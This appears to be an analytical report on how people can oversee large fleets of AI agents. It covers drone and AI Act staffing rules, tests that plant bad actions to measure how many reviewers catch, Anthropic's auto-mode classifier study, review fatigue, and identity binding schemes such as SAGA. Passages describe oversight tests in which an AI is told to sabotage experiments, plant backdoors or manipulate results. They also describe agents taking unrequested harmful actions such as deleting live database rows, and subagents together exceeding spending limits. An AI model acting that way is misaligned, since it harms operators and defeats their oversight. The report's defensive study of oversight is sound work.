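US drone law sets the strictest ratio. Under Part 107, which covers most commercial drones, one person may fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The rule also specifies how to supervise the drone. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the pilot or a network of observers must keep it in sight throughout the flight.

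A pending FAA rule, Part 108, would make it routine to fly drones out of the operator's sight. Under the proposal, the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Operators whose fleets are large enough to raise the risk would need a more demanding licence. AirData, which sells software to drone operators, describes a proposed role called "flight coordinator", held by a person who monitors several aircraft at once and intervenes when necessary. The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, according to Harrison's (2026) *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. It was still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan's (2026) *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, so its terms could differ from the proposal.

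According to Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three driverless vehicles on the road, but has since loosened the requirement. Regulators were worried about the jobs of millions of taxi drivers as well as traffic safety, so the ratio may reflect employment policy as much as how many vehicles one person can supervise.

The European Union's AI Act also sets a ratio, but of people to decisions rather than to machines. Under Article 14, when a remote biometric identification system recognises someone at a distance, for instance by their face, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the check disproportionate. Under such a rule, the team of five's 900 daily reviews would cover 450 decisions,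 however many agents were involved.

### Rules that ask for effective oversight

The AI Act sets no number of overseers for other high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

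Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months.

A team of five well-trained people with a button that stops all 2,000 agents could meet many of these requirements on paper. But they can examine only 0.0375% of the agents' actions, so they would miss most malfunctions that aren't otherwise brought to their attention. The Act sets no minimum level of coverage for effective oversight, so a regulator or a court would have to decide how much is enough.

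These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, including education, justice and remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

Even then, many fleets will remain outside the rules. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that fixes software bugs probably isn't high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably is. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

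Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and sets no ratio of agents to people. It advises organisations to limit in advance what their agents can do, and to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as an irreversible one. It also recommends auditing whether this oversight still works, since reviewers tend to become too trusting. Checkpoints let a small team concentrate on the most important actions, provided there are few checkpoints.

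| Rule | Number it fixes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 107, drones | One drone per pilot, unless waived | In force |
| US Part 108, drones out of sight | None in the proposal, the FAA would judge each plan | Final rule under review |
| China, driverless vehicles | About one remote operator per three vehicles | Since loosened |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people per match, with exceptions | Applies from December 2027 |
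| EU AI Act, other high-risk systems | None, oversight must be effective | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Singapore, agentic AI | None, people approve actions at checkpoints | Voluntary |

### Whether the law should fix a ratio

A fixed ratio is simple to check. An inspector needs the duty roster and the number of agents running, and can ask for both before anything goes wrong. To judge whether oversight is effective, the inspector would have to know how often people intervene and what they miss. The seven car companies withheld how often their staff intervene from a US senator, and they may not know what their staff miss. But Waymo was willing to publish its headcount.

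Operators would also find it hard to hide an understaffed shift, because the staff will notice if there are too few people or the roster is falsified. Effective oversight, by contrast, can disappear without anyone deciding to break a rule, as when overloaded reviewers begin to approve cases by reflex. And if every operator must meet the same ratio, none can undercut its competitors by cutting supervisors.

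The main weakness of a ratio is that it counts all agents equally, although they differ in risk much more than taxis do. A ratio strict enough for agents that pay invoices would tie up people overseeing agents that sort photographs, while a looser ratio suited to sorting photographs would leave payments almost unsupervised. Separate ratios for different levels of risk would help, but they would give operators a reason to understate their agents' risk.

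Agents are also much harder to count than cars. A car has a number plate, and its owner can't merge ten cars into one, but the operator of a software fleet can do something close to that with agents. A single Claude Code session can start hundreds of subagents, so a rule that counts sessions would miss nearly all of them. If the rule counted every subagent, the operator could use fewer agents that each do more. Suppose the team of five replaces its 2,000 agents with 200 that each take 500 actions an hour instead of 50. With all five on duty, the ratio falls from 400 to 1 to 40 to 1, slightly better than Waymo's, but the fleet still takes 2.4 million actions a day. An operator can therefore easily evade a fixed ratio by changing the number of agents, though it is hard to evade through the number of people.

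A rule that counts decisions, like the EU's check on biometric matches, avoids some of this, because a payment counts as one decision no matter how many agents prepared it. Operators could still bundle decisions, as a Claude Code user does when approving a plan for several hundred agents with one click. The rule would have to define a decision narrowly enough to prevent that, which is probably easier for payments and deletions than for open-ended work like writing software.

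Part 107 suggests a compromise in which a low ratio applies by default and an operator who wants a higher one has to convince the regulator that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the logs. But reviewing applications takes time, and a regulator with a small staff could end up approving them as hastily as a saturated reviewer approves actions. Adams hopes the OFFSET results will help persuade the FAA to let one person supervise many drones. The results are good evidence that a trained commander can cope with the workload, but an operator of AI agents would also need to show how many harmful actions its supervisors catch.

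## Measuring how much human review catches

A team's coverage multiplied by its catch rate gives the share of all harmful actions that it catches. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that reviewers recognise among those they examine. An operator can calculate coverage from its logs, but it has to test its reviewers to learn their catch rate. In a large test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people recognised fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

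### Planting known bad cases

An operator can measure how many harmful actions its reviewers catch by writing some itself, such as a command that deletes a customer database, mixing them into the reviewers' ordinary queue, and counting how many they reject. Approval logs alone aren't enough, because they show which actions reviewers rejected but not which of the approved ones were harmful.

The software must display a planted action without running it, so that a wrong approval does no damage. Reviewers may know that tests occur, but they shouldn't be able to tell which cases are tests. The tests should also be rare, because people will probably look harder than usual if every tenth case is planted. Someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so the operator also has to count how many harmless actions the reviewers reject.

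Testing takes little of the reviewers' time. The team of five does 900 reviews a day. If one in a hundred is a planted case, the team has 270 results after 30 days. If the reviewers catch 37 of the planted cases (13.7%), the true catch rate is probably between 10% and 18%. With only 54 results per person, the margin of error for each reviewer is about nine points either way, which is too wide to rank them.

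The result applies only to the kinds of harm the operator thought to plant. Reviewers who notice a deleted database may still miss a payment to a slightly altered account number, so the operator should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind.

A more ambitious version tests the whole oversight system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to automate their own AI research. The company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, add backdoors to its software or manipulate test results, then reports the share of these attempts that its oversight detects. The test requires an isolated copy of the real working environment, which may not be realistic enough. The test also can't show how often agents would attempt such things without instructions.

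### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a classifier decides whether each action is safe enough to go ahead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company compared the classifier with people.

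Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

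Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed. The remaining cases follow from these numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

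Together, the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, below their overall rate of 13.6%. Commands that get past the classifier seem to be harder for people to recognise too. An operator who has a person review what an automated check allows therefore can't count on that person's usual catch rate.

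The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanations, but the people who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session.

The testers may have done worse than people would at work. They had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own files were at risk would have more reason to read a command before approving it. Nobody had told them that checking commands was what mattered, whereas a member of an oversight team would know this. But it probably helped that they knew about the evaluation and that the commands were clearly dangerous, since a harmful action in practice may look routine.

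Anthropic also published these results in the announcement of a product it had to justify. The dangerous commands were presumably the kind the classifier is designed to block, and the company doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. The gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. But 13.6% is the catch rate of hired testers clicking through prompts, and an operator should replace it with its own figure as soon as it has one.

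Data from real sessions also favour the classifier, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

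### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) gives the figure as 93% and attributes inattentive approval to "approval fatigue".

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people review carelessly, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The rate is more informative when compared with how users respond to plans in the same product, where they reject 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Users seem to pay more attention to plans because a plan comes once, in ordinary language, and concerns something they want, while permission prompts come by the dozen and are mostly routine. But they may reject a plan because they had something else in mind, so the 39% doesn't show that they would recognise a dangerous one.

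By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point given up some or all of this review, either by switching to a mode that skips the prompts or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode without prompts, where nobody reviews individual commands before they run, so the catch rate doesn't apply. An operator that tests its reviewers should also check how many actions skip review.

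### The catch rate of the team of five

The team of five examines 0.0375% of its fleet's actions. If it recognises 13.6% of the dangerous ones it examines, the chance that someone will read and recognise a random dangerous action is

0.000375 × 0.136 = 0.000051

or about 1 in 19,600. If the fleet took ten dangerous actions a day, the team would catch one about every five years.

The team's actual chance could be lower or higher. Each member reviews 180 actions a day, far more than the 50 prompts after which the testers caught only 5%. If the team also caught only 5%, its chance would be about 1 in 53,000. But the team spends two minutes on each action, probably much longer than the testers did. Spending four minutes would halve the number of actions the team could review, so it would improve the team's chance only if the catch rate rose above 27.2%.

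The team can gain more by choosing what to review. If all the dangerous actions are among the 24,000 consequential ones each day, and the team spends all its reviews on those, it catches about 1 in 200 of the dangerous actions at the same 13.6%.

### Code review under rising volume

Code review has a longer record of how human review changes as output grows, though that record has no planted cases. Developers usually submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before the change joins the main code.

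*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. The company also had more active developers, so total volume tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, and each had about twice as many changes to handle.

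The median reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people had a fairly fixed amount of time for substantive review, and that most of the extra work got a quick approval or no human review.

The table shows the company's figures alongside those for the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied. For those projects, "before" means early 2024 and "after" means June 2026.

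| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company: changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Company: changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Company: changes with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Open source: human review, no AI use detected | 78% | 79% |
| Open source: human review, bulk accounts | 49% | 20% |
| Open source: comments per 1,000 lines, no AI use detected | 4.0 | 1.8 |
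| Open source: comments per 1,000 lines, bulk accounts | 1.8 | 0.8 |

In the open-source projects, accounts that submit changes in bulk made 15% of merged changes in the second quarter of 2026, up from under 5%. Reviewers left comments on specific lines in 3% to 7% of these accounts' changes, compared with 20% to 26% of everyone else's. Across all groups, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 76% to 68%. An operator who tracks review only for work done without AI could miss such a decline, because the rate for that work held steady.

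A few busy projects account for much of the drop among bulk accounts. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes, the June review rate for these accounts was 44% rather than 20%. Changes with detectable AI use typically had a review rate eight percentage points lower than those without, but this gap disappeared under the same weighting. The gap may therefore have more to do with which projects use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

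None of these figures measures what reviewers catch, since someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully. He and colleagues also found that the share of changes that reverted an earlier one fell slightly as output doubled. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, they found, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviewers caught the same problems. But the revert rate is a weak measure of quality. Someone has to notice a defect before reverting the change, and that becomes less likely as fewer people read the code. Developers can also repair a defect without reverting anything, and hard-to-maintain code may cause trouble only years later. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

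The revert rate is even less informative about rare, dangerous changes. A company could lose all ability to notice sabotage without a visible change in its revert rate. Some older evidence suggests that human review matters for ordinary defects. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects in which participation in code review predicted software quality, measured by defects found after release.

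### Why reviewers stop noticing

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several effects found in decades of research on people who supervise machines. One is automation bias, which leads reviewers to trust a machine's output. People are also more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. A permission prompt follows this order, since the user sees the agent's proposed action before deciding whether to object.

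Reviewers become less vigilant when they rarely find anything. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, someone who reviews 180 a day sees one about every eleven days. Until then, every careless approval turns out fine. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that this can make highly reliable agents harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

Complacency does more damage where reviewers were catching most dangerous actions to begin with, and there a more reliable agent can cause more harm overall. Suppose an upgrade halves the number of dangerous actions from 100 to 50, and complacency halves the share that reviewers catch. If they caught 13.6% before, the number that gets through falls from 86 to 47. If they caught 90%, it rises from 10 to about 28.

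In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the gradual loss of skill among people who supervise machines as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They recommend that organisations rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. At two minutes per review, each member of the team of five would reach 50 cases after 100 minutes, so the team could use planted cases to test whether switching tasks every 90 minutes keeps the catch rate from falling. The planted cases may themselves help, since they give reviewers something to find. Holding reviewers accountable for their decisions may help too. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in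 which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

### What developers do instead of reading everything

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They focused on setting limits and drafting a plan with the agent beforehand, and on reviewing the result afterwards.

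Many developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They checked its plan instead of its code, assuming it had followed the plan. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed. But one whose code had to fit into a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked.

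Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as "necessary adaptations", because agents will always produce more than their users can follow. On this view, someone who checks the plan and the tests is using limited time sensibly, and requiring them to read everything would only make them read badly.

Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews as evidence that people are losing the ability to oversee agents. Someone who checks only plans and tests becomes less familiar with the code and less able to find even simple faults in it, but may still have to answer for the result. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", in a better position to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

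Samir Passi co-wrote all three works, so the two readings don't come from opposing groups of researchers. While analysing the interviews, the researchers at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or simply a way of coping. They settled the question by looking at the developers' motives. But a developer who takes a shortcut for a good reason can still miss harmful actions.

A review shortcut probably works better when the reviewer checks something that the agent's mistake has not affected. If an agent misunderstands the requirements, tests that a person wrote from them can expose the mistake, but tests that the agent wrote may contain the same misunderstanding. Reading an agent's plan can reveal a bad approach, but not whether the agent followed the plan. Two agents may agree because they run on the same model and make the same mistake.

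An operator can measure how much its own reviewers catch by planting changes that pass every test but do the wrong thing, or runs that depart from their approved plans. The interviews don't measure this because they only record what developers say they do. They took place in July and August 2025, mostly with Microsoft employees who gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who supervise larger fleets probably rely on shortcuts even more.

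### Tracing defects back to their reviews

An operator can only plant cases of harms it has imagined. To measure how well reviewers catch other harms, it has to study the defects that reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company takes a random sample of AI-generated work and records how people reviewed each item and how much AI helped them. The company also records any defects, how serious they were and when someone found them. It can then compare how often defects occur after different kinds of review, and how long the defects stay hidden.

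Records of the defects found during and after review give an upper limit on the catch rate. Suppose reviewers find 30 defects in a sample, and 20 more surface later in work they approved. They caught at most 30 out of 50, or 60%. If another 50 defects never surface, the true rate is 30%.

Comparing different kinds of review can also mislead. People tend to review risky work more thoroughly, and risky work probably has more defects, so thorough review may appear to increase defects. The company could avoid this by randomly assigning the depth of review for a small part of the work, as long as no high-risk item gets less review than it needs.

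Chan and colleagues expect these retrospectives to take the most effort of the measures they recommend to companies for tracking oversight. Tracking how much time people spend on review, or listing the actions that agents may take without approval, is easier. Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives reveal problems late and set no clear limit on automation. An operator could set its own limit, for instance by deciding in advance not to add agents while its catch rate on planted cases is below a certain level.

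Chan and colleagues also suggest counting incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert real work. A low count is hard to interpret, because the agents may be behaving well or the overseers may be missing most attempts. An operator that knows its coverage and catch rate can roughly estimate the true total. If the team of five reviewed actions at random with a catch rate of 13.6% and found three dangerous ones, the best estimate of the total would be about 59,000.

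## Tying each agent to an accountable person

When a reviewer catches a harmful action, someone still has to repair the damage and correct the agent. Inside a company, the logs usually show who started the agent, but a website or supplier that dealt with it may see only an account name. Identity binding gives outsiders a verifiable link from an agent to the person or organisation behind it, so they know whom to ask about an action. The link is of little use if anyone can create identities for free.

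### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

The social network Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and soon listed 1.5 million registered AI agents. Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained only about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit how fast people could register agents, so someone could create millions with a simple loop of code. It also did not check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

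The average of 88 is misleading. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, had his own agent register a million users, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. If that million is part of the 1.5 million, one person accounted for two thirds of the network, and the other owners had about 30 agents each. There may also be fewer than 17,000 people behind the 17,000 owner records, because each record held an email address and an X account name, and one person can have several of both.

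Each Moltbook agent had a secret key for posting. The key could show that two posts came from the same source, but not that two agents had different owners. The open database also contained the keys, so for a while anyone could post as any agent, and a key didn't prove even that two posts came from the same source. Moltbook fixed the vulnerabilities within about three hours of Wiz's report.

### What identity binding involves

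*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides identity binding into two steps. Someone authenticates a legal identity, such as that of a person or a company, and then links it to an agent or its actions. Similarly, a number plate identifies a car, and a registry links the car to a person.

The link between an agent and a person is only as reliable as whoever vouches for the person's identity. A bank that has checked a customer's documents can vouch for a real person, while a website that asked only for an email address can often vouch only for a pseudonym. Those who vouch may also be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

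An operator can bind one agent to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work, the company, or an insurer that has taken on some of the liability. The operator also has to decide how finely to link actions to identities. Linking every mouse click is probably infeasible, so Chan and colleagues ask whether linking groups of actions would be better.

The accountable person's identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when someone needs it, for instance to bring a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The intermediary could also confirm only that a real person is responsible. Who may ask for the name, and under what conditions, is an open question. A public register could also link agents to accountable people, but what it should contain and its legal force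 are separate issues.

### How SAGA links an agent to its user

SAGA (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a prototype from Northeastern University, uses cryptographic signatures to link each agent to an accountable person. Each signer has a private key for producing signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. The system relies on a central registry called the Provider.

1. Alice registers herself. She creates a pair of keys, and a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, signs a certificate that links her public key to her email address. The Provider asks an outside identity service to verify that she is a real person, then stores her certificate.
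2. Alice registers her agent. She gives it a name, creates keys for it, and signs these together with its device and network address. She also uploads a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy, which lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each may use. The Provider checks her signatures, enters the agent under her user name and signs the entry. Bob does the same for his agent.
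3. Alice's agent asks the Provider for access to Bob's. If Bob's contact policy permits it, the Provider sends the address of Bob's agent, its public keys and one of its one-time keys. Alice's agent checks Bob's signatures on them.
4. Alice's agent contacts Bob's and presents the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own entry. Bob's agent checks the signature and Alice's certificate, and now knows that this agent belongs to Alice.
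5. The two agents compute a shared secret. Alice's agent has a secret number *a* and has published g^a, while Bob's agent has a secret *b* behind the one-time key g^b. Each raises the other's public value to its own secret power, and both get g^(ab), because (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b. They calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so an eavesdropper who sees only the public values can't feasibly find the result.
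6. Bob's agent uses the shared secret to encrypt an access token, which contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public key of Alice's agent. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request. Bob's agent checks that the token belongs to the sender, has not expired and has requests left.

The researchers tried eight attacks on SAGA. It blocked seven, including one in which an agent presented a token meant for another agent. In the eighth, the attacker had a valid token and could keep communicating until the token ran out. SAGA added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that took between half a minute and six minutes.

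These tests cover only the steps after sign-up. Syros and colleagues assume that the identity service can tell real people from impostors and that nobody can register an agent in someone else's name. If the identity service accepts a forged document, every later signature will be valid but identify the wrong person. They also designed SAGA for personal devices, with one agent of each kind per device, so a fleet of thousands is well outside its intended use.

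### Making identities scarce

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating false identities. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. Agents make such attacks easier because each false identity can now hold a conversation or build a reputation.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents have no physical body to verify and that an attacker can copy them very easily. A number computed from an agent's model may be the nearest thing to a fingerprint. It changes if someone swaps the model, but all copies of the same model share it, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Ramil and colleagues also argue that a central registrar suits agents poorly, because copies appear and vanish at machine speed on platforms that don't trust each other. They propose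 that each agent derive an identifier from its own public key. Because new keys are also easy to create, their scheme ties each agent to a human owner as well.

Syros and colleagues write that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, because every agent must have a unique, registered identity. But the registration steps don't limit the number of agents per user, so one person could still register a thousand. The protection comes from being able to trace all thousand back to that person. Verified people remain scarce, so a website could prevent this kind of attack on a poll by giving each verified person one vote, but it would still be vulnerable if it gave every agent a vote.

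Agent identities can also be tied to hardware. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry with five tiers of assurance. In the top two, each identity requires a physical anchor, either a computer's security chip or a security token such as a smart card. An anchor that has backed one identity can never back another. Because one chip often holds several certified keys, the proposal also specifies which key counts. Otherwise, the chip's owner could get an identity for each key.

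If the team's 2,000 agents ran on 20 servers with one chip each, only 20 could get a top-tier identity that way. The other 1,980 would each need a token, for a total of $99,000 at a guess of $50 per token. They could instead use the lower tiers, which accept cloud-based or software keys, but those tiers don't limit the number of identities because key holders can create more keys.

Drake's registry also does not allow an agent's record to include the operator's contact details, although other services may link them to the agent's identifier. The record can therefore show that two agents rely on different hardware, but not who is accountable for them.

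The proposal is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it, but it has no formal standing there. Version 05, dated 27 October 2026, expires on 30 April 2027 unless Drake updates it. The first implementation the draft lists is 1id.com, Drake's own organisation.

An operator could also put down a deposit for each agent and lose it if the agent misbehaves. On blockchains, people call the deposit a "stake" and its loss "slashing". *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its model of how agents and blockchains interact. Ramil and colleagues want owners to commit collateral before their agents act, which could help victims even if an owner denies responsibility.

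A deposit costs honest operators little, because they get it back. But no one can take the deposit until someone notices misbehaviour, and a team that examines 0.0375% of its agents' actions would miss nearly all of it.

| Scarce resource | What a million identities would require | Does it name an accountable person? |
|---|---|---|
| None (Moltbook) | A loop of code | No |
| One verified person per identity | A million people willing to lend their names | Yes |
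| Hardware | $50 million, at $50 per token | Not by itself |
| Deposits | $10 million locked up, at $10 per agent | Not by itself |

An operator that has to answer for its agents needs verified people or companies behind them, even if it also uses hardware or deposits. Hardware can make keys harder to steal, and deposits can provide money for compensation.

### Subagents that live for seconds

Suppose each of the 2,000 agents starts ten subagents an hour, and each subagent runs for a minute. The fleet then creates 480,000 subagents a day. SAGA's Provider takes 213 milliseconds of processing time to register an agent, so registering them all would take about 28 hours of processing time a day. Two processors in parallel could do that, but after a year the registry would contain 175 million entries, nearly all for subagents that no longer exist.

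Requiring human involvement is a bigger obstacle. SAGA lets only users register agents, so that agents can't register others without human oversight. Each of the five people would have to approve 96,000 registrations a day, so they would have to let software sign for them, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Under Drake's top tiers, each subagent would also permanently use up a physical anchor.

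It is more practical to register the 2,000 lasting agents and let each issue short-lived credentials to its subagents. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes this kind of arrangement, in which an agent may run for minutes and its subagents' permissions derive from its own. The parent agent could sign a credential containing the subagent's identifier, task, permissions and an expiry time ten minutes away. A website would check the parent's signature on the credential and Alice's signature on the parent's registry entry, without looking up the subagent itself.

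Issuing each subagent its own credentials also distinguishes the subagents from each other. If an agent instead copies itself under SAGA, the copy inherits its identity and keys, and nobody outside can tell which of them acted. But credentials that expire in minutes are of little use when a complaint arrives weeks later, unless the operator has recorded which agent issued each one and for what task. An attacker who takes over a parent agent can also issue valid credentials in Alice's name to any number of harmful subagents.

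#### Chains of delegation

A subagent may delegate work to another company's agent, which then starts its own subagents. Many online services rely on OAuth, a standard that lets software act for a user with a token instead of the user's password. According to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, OAuth can represent one agent acting for another, but doesn't fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to B and B then calls on C. Chan and colleagues write that an OAuth token works for only one service and can't link subagents to the agent that created them.

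Narrowing permissions at every step doesn't stop agents from together exceeding what a person allowed. If Alice lets an agent spend $500 and it gives ten subagents a limit of $500 each, no subagent can exceed Alice's limit, but together they can spend $5,000. Someone has to keep a running total for the whole chain. That is harder when the chain crosses into another organisation because, as Reid and colleagues point out, no single organisation then controls every agent in it.

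#### Withdrawing a credential

If someone steals an agent's keys, its owner needs to make the credential useless. Other parties can ask the registry before every request whether the credential is still valid, or the credential can expire quickly and require renewal. Frequent checks limit the damage but add delay. Syros and colleagues estimate the delay for *m* requests as

(round-trip time to the Provider + 7 ms) × *m*/*Q*, with *m*/*Q* rounded up,

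where *Q* is the number of requests each token allows. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, 100 requests give these results:

| Requests per token | Total added delay | Most requests before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 seconds | 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 seconds | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 100 |

Limiting the number of requests a credential can make is safer than limiting only how long it lasts. The team's agents take 50 actions an hour, but a thief could take thousands with a stolen credential that lasts an hour.

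The lookups take little processing time. SAGA's Provider handles one in about 1.5 milliseconds, so a lookup for each of the fleet's 2.4 million daily actions would take about an hour of processing a day. If each token covered ten requests, the lookups would take about six minutes. A registry that served a thousand such fleets at one lookup per action would need roughly 40 processors, which is a manageable load. But if that registry fails, agents in every fleet it serves will be unable to renew their credentials.

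The two schemes also differ on who can withdraw an identity. In SAGA, Alice can deactivate her agent, and Bob can block it from contacting his. Under Drake's proposal, nobody can revoke an identity, so each website has to decide whether to keep dealing with an agent that has misbehaved. Stopping a whole group of agents at once requires other tools.

### The state of the standards

No finished standard yet covers the whole link from a subagent to an accountable person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on this through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, whether to tie it to hardware, and how to revoke the agent's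 keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

By November, the work had not gone much further. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments and described the project as a possibility. NIST had also published a summary of the responses and two blog posts. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades, a view NIST drew from the public comments. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

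The planned project would not cover agents from untrusted outside sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. It would therefore help a company track its own agents, but not a website facing a crowd of agents like Moltbook's.

Other bodies are at a similar stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that the identity systems that agents rely on are still maturing. Industry guidance exists, including the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 proposed standards for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain were final. The US government has no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

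An operator can build much of the link between an agent and an accountable person from existing standards. OpenID Connect can verify the person who logs in, OAuth can carry permissions, and SPIFFE can identify the running software. The operator still has to keep its own record of which agent started which.

### Privacy, exclusion and theft

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identity binding reduces anonymity, which can endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not be appropriate for every use of agents. The privacy objection seems strongest for individuals who use an agent to read or publish, and weakest for companies whose agents move other people's money.

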